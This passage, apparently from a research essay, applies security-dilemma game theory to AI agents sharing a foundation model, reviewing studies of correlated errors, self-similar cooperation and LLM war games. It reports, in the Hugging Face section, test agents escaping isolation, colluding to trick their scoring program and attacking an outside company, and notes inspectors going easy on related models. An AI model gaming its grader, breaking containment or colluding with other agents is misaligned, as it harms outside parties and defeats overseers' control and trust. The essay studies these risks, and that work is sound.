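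If competition is so fierce that any disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues think agents might all converge on nearly the same goals. Two types might instead persist side by side. Suppose two passive agents get 5 each when they meet, an aggressive agent takes 8 from a passive one and leaves it 2, and two aggressive agents lose 10 each. The two types do equally well when a fifth of agents are aggressive. That share happens to equal the prior in the worked example, but here the payoffs determine it. If two aggressive agents lost only 4 each, a third of agents would be aggressive. Making war less destructive would then make aggressive agents more common, an effect that a model with a fixed prior leaves out.

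The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own instruction files, but they could undo such a change in seconds, so it would not reassure anyone. For now, lasting changes are mainly up to developers. A developer whose agents need the trust of other companies' agents has much the same incentive to train them to be peaceful, or to pretend that it has done so.

### Opponents that nobody has noticed

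The worked example also assumes that there are only two players and that each knows about the other. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, an agent that wants to survive has located another agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Agents it has not noticed may attack it, help it or strike the agent it has located. Dam proves that if the located agent is close enough to respond at once, the choice that would be best without the unnoticed agents remains best under every belief about them only while the probability that any of them acts is below a threshold. This threshold is below one half, except that for collaboration it can approach one if the agent knows its partner completely and expects no help from outsiders. The result does not apply to an agent that knows every other choice would destroy it. In Dam's example of an opponent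 known to attack at every step, the threshold for preferring a strike to doing nothing is 0.445 over two later steps, 0.398 over six and 0.039 over two hundred. For collaboration with a reliable partner over sixty later steps, it is 0.459. Above the threshold, some belief favours a different choice, but that belief need not be likely. The result therefore limits what a two-player model can prove, but does not show that the model's advice is wrong. This limit matters on open networks, where an agent can rarely be sure that it has found everyone who might respond.

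## What changes when agents share a foundation model

Many of the unfamiliar agents that an agent meets on an open network may share its foundation model. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, and so can spread the cost of training one over millions of copies. Kydd's model does not fit encounters between such agents well, because he draws the two players' motives and errors independently. Agents that share a model may want similar things and make similar mistakes. They may also be able to predict each other by asking what they would do themselves, which gives them a source of evidence that Kydd's players lack.

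### Similar motives

Suppose 20% of all agents are greedy, as in the worked example, but the motives of two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.5. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the motives were unrelated, and 1 that they always matched.) A security-seeking agent can then treat its own motive as evidence about the other's. Before it receives any message, it puts the probability that the other is greedy at 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. A false alarm raises this to

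0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) = 0.21.

This is below 0.3, so the agent does not arm. If the other agent is also a security-seeker, it does not arm either, and the two never fight. A correlation of about 0.23 would be enough to prevent the fighting, because it brings the starting probability below the 15.5% at which alarms begin to matter.

A greedy agent that reasons the same way reaches the opposite conclusion, and puts the probability that another agent with the same foundation model is greedy at 0.6. Kydd argued that greedy and security-seeking states have no rational reason to interpret the same public information differently. Agents with correlated motives do have a reason, because each agent's own motive is private evidence about the other's.

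Trusting another agent because it shares the same foundation model can lead to large losses if the trust is misplaced. An agent that never arms or strikes loses 20 to every greedy agent it meets. If 10% of its opponents are greedy, it loses 2,000 over 1,000 meetings, compared with 3,320 in the worked example. But if the agents' motives aren't actually correlated and 20% of its opponents are greedy, it loses 4,000. The agent also has to know its own motive to infer another agent's from it, and an agent whose motive depends on its instructions may not know it.

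Nobody seems to have measured this correlation. Misconduct under threat varies with a trait of the model, but instructions and surrounding software also have large effects, which suggests that the correlation is above zero and well below 1.

### Similar mistakes

When two near-copies inspect each other, both may have a false alarm at once if their shared model tends to mistake one of its own harmless habits for a threat. If two security-seekers each have a 30% false-alarm rate and the correlation between their false alarms is 0.5, both are alarmed in 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of their meetings, compared with 9% when the errors are unrelated. If they do not know about the correlation, they fight in every meeting where both are alarmed.

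If they do know, an alarmed agent that sees the other arm has a better innocent explanation. Given its own false alarm, a peaceful near-copy would have had one too with probability 0.65, not 0.3. Its belief that the other is greedy therefore rises only to

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24 × 0.65) = 0.47,

which is below 0.5, so neither strikes. The table shows other correlations, with motives independent and the thresholds fixed. As in the comparison of different priors, an unarmed agent can still strike.

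| Correlation of false alarms | Belief in greed if alarmed and the other arms | Belief in greed if reassured and the other arms | Fights between security-seekers unaware of the correlation | Fights if both know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 14% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 19.5% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 25% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 30% | 0% |

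The second and third columns show the beliefs of agents that know the correlation. Knowing about a weak correlation does not help, because an alarmed agent's belief stays above 0.5 until the correlation reaches about 0.4. Knowing about a strong correlation creates a new danger, because an agent that has received a reassuring message expects a peaceful near-copy to have received one too, so the other agent looks greedy if it arms. Above a correlation of about 0.64, the reassured agent strikes when the other arms, and the two fight whenever only one of them has had a false alarm.

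Even at 0.5, where security-seekers never fight, they still lose to greedy agents, because an agent that excuses armed opponents also excuses the greedy ones. Over 1,000 meetings it loses 4,000, all of it to greedy agents. It would lose 4,160 if it did not know about the correlation, and 3,320 if the errors were unrelated. Knowing about the correlation reduces the loss by only 160 because the other agent's behaviour has become weaker evidence and the agent has no other evidence to replace it.

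There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models and 12,032 other questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

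In the larger set, a shared base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared company by about 7. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using another measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An agent could therefore be closely related to another without having that information, which would put it in the "unaware" column of the table.

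These percentages don't measure how strongly false alarms are correlated across models. Two judges that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent is greedy, always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on this. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the paper's questions right, although the best single model got 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70% of the time, a majority would be right about 95% of the time. So an agent that asked several models whether a rival was dangerous might gain little from the extra opinions.

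Shared errors also affect inspection. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company more. An inspector built on the same model as the agent it inspects might overlook greedy behaviour in the same way.

In another of their experiments, simulated employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. Even when 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably weaker, so errors alone don't explain the gap. But the result suggests that a peaceful agent whose manner happens to resemble a greedy agent's might look greedy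 to nearly everyone it met.

### Predicting an opponent by consulting oneself

At a correlation of 0.5, peace depends on each alarmed agent expecting a frightened opponent to hold back. If both agents run on the same model, each can check whether to expect this by working out what it would do in the other's place, or by running a copy of itself there. A security-seeker that predicts restraint has enough reason to hold back, unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

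But each agent's choice depends on its prediction, and the prediction depends on the choice, so the agents can consistently predict either that both will hold back or that both will strike. One controversial solution is evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. If it cooperates, its near-copy probably will too. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, so it recommends defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy.

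*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns the evidential idea into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games. All players start with the same strategy, and a player who considers switching assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b, the players' similarity. The players are in equilibrium if no switch would raise that player's expected payoff. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must use the strategy that is best for all of them if they all use it. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above one half.

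Applied to the worked example, the concept can rule out mutual attack. Suppose two security-seekers both plan to strike, so each will lose 10. If one holds back instead and the other does the same with probability b, its expected loss is 20 × (1 − b), which is less than 10 once b exceeds one half. If there is also a probability p that the other is greedy and strikes regardless, b must exceed

0.5 / (1 − p).

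If an agent believes there is a 0.47 probability that its opponent is greedy, their similarity, b, has to be about 0.95 for self-consultation to reassure it, and at a probability of 0.66 no similarity is high enough. Self-consultation therefore helps most when suspicion is already low, and even then it reassures an agent only about opponents that share its motive.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason like this. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They ran each setting only ten times per model. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level,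 and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% of runs when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero.

The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good. As the similarity score rose, they more often argued that similar players will choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. More capable models may find this argument more persuasive, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation that linked capability to more favourable views of evidential decision theory. In the Stag Hunt, which is closer to the security dilemma, the score affected behaviour mainly when it was low. Telling agents that they differ may therefore reduce cooperation in that game more than telling them they are alike increases it.

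### Cooperation from a similarity score

To rely on similarity, agents need to know how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, studies pairs of programs that receive a single number measuring how differently they make the decision at hand. Unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies, these programs can tolerate small differences, and they don't have to read each other's code. A mediator could supply the number, or agents could roughly estimate it from knowing that the same software produced them both.

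In an example from the paper, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the measured difference it receives is no greater than that threshold. This measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

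Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect sometimes. The gap is now 0.1, so its program cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8 and defects 20% of the time. Each defection raises its payoff by 1, for an average gain of 0.2. But the other program's choice also depends on the gap, and it now defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first player's average payoff by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Becoming less cooperative makes a player less similar to the other, whose program then defects more often.

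Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents who see only a single number for how different they are can sustain every outcome they could by reading each other's code, provided the measure of difference is suitable. A badly chosen measure can also sustain outcomes that favor one player, but under some natural conditions the best equilibrium in a symmetric game is unique and treats both players alike. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and learning programs with random starting points usually learned to defect. Programs that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

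This approach is attractive for the security dilemma because the score does not have to reveal a motive. To get peace from similar opponents, a greedy agent has to submit a policy that resembles theirs, and so restrains itself. However, the score must measure how the two agents will decide in their interaction with each other, and language models seem to accept scores that do not.

Kundu and colleagues told models that their score came from one of ten sources, including a personality test, moral dilemmas and a difficult academic exam. The source made little difference. Two of the sources were die rolls and coin tosses, and only two of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised that these meant nothing. Even those two sometimes cooperated when a meaningless score was 100%. People can be swayed as easily, since they tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

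The models also overestimated how alike they were. On the academic exam, their answers differed so much that a similarity score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. When they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and cooperated much more. A language model that predicts an unfamiliar agent by asking what it would do itself may wrongly assume that the two are alike. A greedy agent would not need to fake much similarity, because any high score might be enough to win cooperation.

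### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

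OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They mostly shared ideas for tricking the program they expected to score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how that program worked. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

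The incident shows how far near-copies can coordinate without anyone arranging it. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. They often understood messages that seemed too terse for a newcomer to follow. METR thinks this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. But the agents did not all act alike. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out, and another joined but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers.

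METR did not notice agents free-riding on one another's work. Some agents ran experiments for the group even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. Duclaux and colleagues find these sacrifices puzzling because, in standard game theory, rational players never choose an action that is worse for them whatever the others do.

The shared model is only one possible explanation for the agents' sacrifices. Some agents thought their own task was already going to fail, so they had little to lose from a sacrifice. Others gave in to pressure from agents that reminded them of a promise. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The incident included no comparison group of agents on unrelated models, so we cannot tell how much the shared model contributed.

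It shows even less about trust between rivals. One agent's passing score took nothing away from the others, and no agent stood to gain by attacking another. The agents shared an aim and a developer, and their victim was an outside company. Unlike Kydd's players, they had little need to ask whether the others were greedy at their expense. METR's figures also cover only agents that used the board, so they do not show how many of the tens of thousands of agents would have joined if they had found it.

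Suspicion did appear where the agents' plans collided. One agent found its work overwritten and thought the culprit might be reckless or malicious. Another admitted that it had accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By 13 July, at least 19 had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature proves who sent a message but not what the sender wants, so it would have done little to reassure two agents in the situation Kydd describes.

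The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warns that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The judges that Kim and colleagues studied were likewise lenient towards related models.

### When instructions or fine-tuning undo the likeness

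Exact copies are rare outside a single developer's experiments. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompts. They also cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other to reason as they did, rather than on whether it was the same model. Expected similarity in reasoning seems the right test, because two agents on one model may reason differently if one is told to protect a client and the other is told to win by any means.

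Instructions and fine-tuning may remove some similarities between agents more easily than others. An operator can change an agent's goal with a sentence, but its mistaken ideas about which behaviour is threatening are harder to remove because people may not know about them. Kim and colleagues found substantial agreement on errors even between models from different companies, so a little fine-tuning is unlikely to make two agents built on the same model err independently. Agents could therefore have unrelated motives but correlated false alarms.

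This combination is bad for security-seekers because they lose the reassurance that a common motive would have given them, yet when one side has a false alarm, the other is still likely to have one too. A third party that would benefit from a war might also be able to alarm both sides with the same misleading message. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies are vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks.

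A developer can measure the correlation of errors before releasing a model. It can give thousands of pairs of copies peaceful instructions, have the copies in each pair assess each other, and count how often both raise a false alarm. It can repeat the test with different instructions and fine-tuned versions to see how quickly the correlation falls. A rough guess would not be enough, because the table shows that the right response to an armed agent built on the same foundation model changes at correlations of about 0.4 and 0.64.

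An agent cannot use such a test to learn which operators will choose the model. If agents trust others that run on the same model, a greedy operator has a reason to use the same model as its victims. Suppose 1,000 agents run on a model and 100 of them are greedy. At that share, false alarms do not lead any agent to arm. If 66 more greedy agents join to exploit this trust, the greedy share passes 15.5% and the security-seekers begin to arm after alarms again. Proof that an opponent runs on the same model is then of little use without proof of the opponent's instructions.

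## How language-model agents judge and treat one another in simulated crises

In Kydd's model, players update their beliefs correctly and then act on them, but language-model agents may do neither. If two agents escalate because they misread the evidence or ignored their own conclusions, the conflict is not a rational spiral, and better evidence about motives might not have prevented it. Researchers have tested these agents in simulated crises and in simpler games that reveal more of what the agents believe.

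### War games between language models

An early and much-cited experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that eight agents each played a country for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions. Each simulation began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber-attack. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), all five models tested showed some form of escalation, and arms races developed even from the neutral start. This looks like a security-dilemma spiral, but the agents may have copied how countries behave in accounts of past crises. The experiment also used models that are now long out of date.

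Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to strategic nuclear war. In 95% of games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

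Payne's agents had no private motives to discover, because each side's briefing described the other leader's temperament and appetite for risk, and one side was always the aggressor. The agents also forecast their rivals' moves rather than their motives. On a scale that reached 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' moves by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. These errors do not show whether suspicion rose by the right amount, because a rival's next move depends on its fears and position as well as its motive.

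In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, but this did not reassure its rivals for long. They learned that they could safely escalate, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. In Payne's game, however, the side that acts more aggressively gains territory at the other's expense, so a player benefits from pushing back even a harmless neighbour. Because the game rewarded the rivals for escalating, we cannot infer from this result how a security-seeker would respond to restraint.

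One scenario comes closer to Kydd's alarming message. In it, the models read that the rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In one game, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war by turn 4. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions because it doubted the intelligence. The scenario describes the intelligence as highly reliable, but the background briefing that Claude cited gives it only moderate confidence. Without a definite error rate for the intelligence, neither response can be judged correct or mistaken.

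The simulation also created accidents by replacing between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level moves with more aggressive ones and informing only the side that had made the move. No model told its rival that such a move was unintended, and rivals treated these moves as deliberate. Payne sees the rivals' interpretation as the well-known human error of explaining other people's conduct by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

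Whether it was an error depends on the rival. Suppose 10% of moves go wrong, and a rival deliberately exceeds its announcements 65% of the time, roughly as Claude did at the higher levels. Of the moves that exceed an announcement, the share that are purely accidental is then

0.35 × 0.1 / (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1) = 5%.

The share is 47% for a rival that deliberately exceeds its announcements only 10% of the time, close to GPT-5.2's overall rate. Assuming the worst is therefore reasonable against the first rival but a serious mistake against the second.

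### A repeated security dilemma

A game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), by Maxim Chupilkin, comes closest to testing the security dilemma itself. In each period, agents running on the same model choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games of each of four versions.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 | Wars with a single attacker |
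|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 25 of 52 |
| The same, with messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 27 of 34 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 14 of 65 |
| Two agents, ten periods announced | 100% | 60 of 80 | 28 of 80 |

The last row suggests that the models understood their incentives. If both agents know which period is the final one, each does best to attack then, which gives each a reason to attack one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Some of the models wrote out this argument.

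However, these wars are not rational spirals. Chupilkin told every agent that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing. Each agent was therefore greedy in the sense used here, and no agent's motive was private. Most wars also began before either agent had seen the other do anything. In the first version, the two agents had nearly identical prompts in period 1. When only one attacked, the most likely reason is therefore randomness in the model's output, not a difference in evidence as in Kydd's model.

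Restraint may have reassured the agents, since 28 of the 29 games in the first version that continued past period 1 stayed peaceful to the end. But Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in this version, played 20 of those 28 games, so most of the agents may not have needed reassurance.

The effect of messages is also not entirely clear. First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 with messaging, but agents could read each other's messages only from period 2 onwards, so the content of the messages cannot explain this drop. The agents may have held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because the prompt's mention of messages made them more cooperative.

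Other experiments on communication between agents give mixed results. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of cooperative agents that could exchange messages in ordinary language cooperated at least 98% of the time in one-shot games. Pairs of selfish agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated only 4% of the time in a one-shot Stag Hunt, and 50% when the game was repeated. Repetition mostly reduced cooperation in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The 4% rate is surprising because even a selfish player does best by hunting the stag if its partner will too. These agents may have expected their partners to defect, or may have taken "selfish" as an instruction to defect. Experiments that assign motives with such labels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

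### Whether agents revise their beliefs correctly

Measuring whether an agent updates by the right amount is easiest when its beliefs are expressed as odds. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the other agent is greedy by the probability of seeing that evidence if the other is greedy, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is not. In the worked example, seeing the other arm multiplies an alarmed agent's odds by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which raises its probability that the other is greedy from 0.37 to 0.66.

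One game in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) gives three open-weight models an opponent that belongs to one of two types and keeps to that type's pattern of play. The researchers asked each model which type it was facing, and also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's internal activity. They then compared the change in the model's odds after each move with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

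In the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, the beliefs read by the probe changed by about the right amount in early rounds but too little in later ones. By round 10, the correlation between the models' belief changes and the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. The models' stated beliefs were usually less accurate than those the probe read, so asking an agent about its suspicions may be a poor way to find out what it has learned.

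The models had the most trouble identifying a player's type when they had to work out from payoffs how each type would behave. Players in Kydd's model of the security dilemma have to do the same when they infer a motive from a decision to arm. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time when the prompt described how each type plays, but accuracy sometimes fell almost to the level of guessing when the types differed only in their payoffs.

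Updating too little can make a spiral less likely. If the alarmed agent in the worked example moves its log-odds less than 45% as far as it should after seeing the other agent arm, its belief stays below 0.5 and it does not strike. Overreacting is more dangerous, because an agent that moves its log-odds more than about 1.6 times as far as it should after an alarming message will pass 0.5 on the message alone. If such agents can strike at once, two security-seekers fight in 51% of their meetings instead of 9%. The drift that Sobotka and colleagues found is in the safer direction, but an agent that underreacts to threats may also underreact to signs of peace.

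*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that a language model can be treated as roughly Bayesian about an opponent's strategy, provided the model does not rule out what the opponent actually does. This is compatible with Llama's good early updates. However, the paper's evidence comes from repeated games in stable environments, whereas crises are often short and opponents may change their behaviour partway through.

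### Whether agents act on their beliefs

An agent can judge its opponent correctly and still choose badly. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to decode models' beliefs and calculated the best reply to those beliefs, which would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' behavior but did not consistently raise their payoffs. However, a probe may detect information that the model never uses, so it may overstate what the model "believes" in any ordinary sense.

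*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) finds a closer link. Models that correctly identified their opponent were more likely to choose the best action. But in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the model's final judgment of its opponent was wrong. Models that could not identify their opponent tended to defect. In a security dilemma, an agent with this tendency would arm because it was unsure, even if the probability of greed was too low to justify arming. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker-playing agents that could keep notes on their opponents changed their play about twice as much as agents without memory, though one of the tests of this effect was not statistically significant.

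### Calibration about facts and about other agents

Language models are often overconfident about facts. In *CogBattery* (2026), 54 models answered 65.9% of the calibration questions correctly, with an average confidence of 85.9%. People answered 72.2% correctly, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The models varied widely, and only 21 were both less accurate and more confident than people.

These figures don't measure how well a model judges other agents, which also depends on what those agents believe, as the example of different priors showed.

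*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) comes closer, using a board game with a partly hidden position. It asked models for their beliefs separately from their moves. One model was right in only 1 of the 62 captures it made with high stated confidence. Kydd's players would treat a source that is wrong this often as evidence for the opposite, but this model kept acting on its own judgement. Four other set-ups showed a weaker form of the pattern. However, the models still had to infer a position rather than a motive, and the opponent changed that position almost at random.

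### Telling a rational spiral from other escalation

Escalation looks much the same whatever its cause, but the possible causes predict different responses when an experimenter changes the set-up.

| Cause of the escalation | What should change how often agents arm | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rational spiral | The share of greedy agents, the reliability of messages, the first-strike advantage | The story and the wording |
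| Biased updating | The same things, but by the wrong amount | The story and the wording |
| Imitation of training texts | The story, such as a nuclear crisis instead of a trade dispute | The stated probabilities and payoffs |
| Sensitivity to wording | Rephrasing, the order of the options, the language of the prompt | The stated probabilities and payoffs |

There is good evidence that models' advice depends on things that should not matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Changing the countries and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of these prompts, although only the order of the options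 changed between runs. A player who applies Bayes' rule to the same facts reaches the same belief every time, and has no reason to vary its choice unless two options are equally good.

Jensen and colleagues also summarise a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The choice of language is not evidence of an opponent's motive. The effects of other changes are harder to interpret. Three models chose nuclear options more often after reading that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, but a threat to survival is a real reason to act differently. GPT-5.2's average move in Payne's games rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one. A deadline also changes the incentives, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully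 separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

Imitation is the hardest cause to rule out. In one of Payne's games, Claude described the situation as a "classic security dilemma spiral" and de-escalated, but in another it identified the spiral and escalated anyway. A model trained on Jervis's work can reproduce his reasoning whether or not that reasoning determines its choice.

None of these studies separates a rational spiral from the other causes. To do so, a study would have to give agents private motives, record what they believe about each other's motives, and let them respond to each other's arming. We found no study that does all three, though one may exist.

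### What role-play can show about deployed agents

The main criticism of these simulations is that a model playing a president loses nothing if its country is destroyed. It may treat the crisis as fiction, where escalation makes for a better story, or recognise it as a test. Payne's scenarios also encourage escalation. In one, the model reads that its country will lose its allies if it backs down, and in another, that hesitation means annihilation.

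Payne replies that models need a recognisable setting to reason about, and that the setting did not determine what they did. Each of the three models played both sides, and they behaved very differently when given the same texts. In one alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. I think these differences rebut the objection that the prompts determined the outcome, but not the objection that the models were role-playing, since different models may have learned to play the same role differently.

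Deployed agents, like simulated ones, get their roles and goals from text, and an agent that negotiates for a firm does not suffer the firm's losses. The simulations can therefore show how a model behaves when its prompt describes a conflict, as some real prompts will. They are much weaker evidence about how agents behave in routine work, when nobody has told them they face an enemy. Payne's specific escalation rates deserve little weight because they come from only 21 games and from models that newer versions have since replaced.

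### An experiment that would test the model

A direct test could use the worked example. The experimenter would give each agent a payoff table that makes it greedy or security-seeking, without using either word, and tell both agents that 20% of players have the greedy table. Each agent would then receive a private message about the other agent, with a known error rate of 30%. Before each choice, each agent would state the probability that the other is greedy and how often it expects a security-seeker to arm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a similar method, in which agents bet on what other agents will do next.

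To judge an agent's reaction, an experimenter needs to know how often the agent expects security-seekers to arm. After an alarming message, an agent that expects 30% of them to arm should raise its belief to 0.66 when it sees the other arm, but only to 0.54 if it expects half of them to. An agent that reported 0.66 in both cases would be overreacting in the second. Without this estimate, the experimenter could mistake a wrong belief about how others behave for a failure to apply Bayes' rule.

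The experimenter would also know which messages were false. With the example's fixed thresholds, two security-seekers should fight only if both have had a false alarm. They should never fight if the experimenter makes their motives public, or if being caught unprepared is no worse for them than open war. Any fights that remain under those conditions have some other cause. Repeating the test as a nuclear crisis, a trade dispute and a set of unlabelled choices, in several languages, would show how much of the escalation comes from the story or the wording.

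This would take many more games than the existing studies ran. For a fight rate of 9% between security-seekers, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 20 games and about 2 points with 1,000.

To address the criticism about role-play, researchers could build the same choice into ordinary tasks. For example, two coding agents might share a server on which each can lock the other out, and a locked-out agent cannot finish its task. Researchers would have less control over what the agents believed about each other. But if the models that armed most readily in the abstract game also locked each other out most often, the game would be harder to dismiss as role-play.
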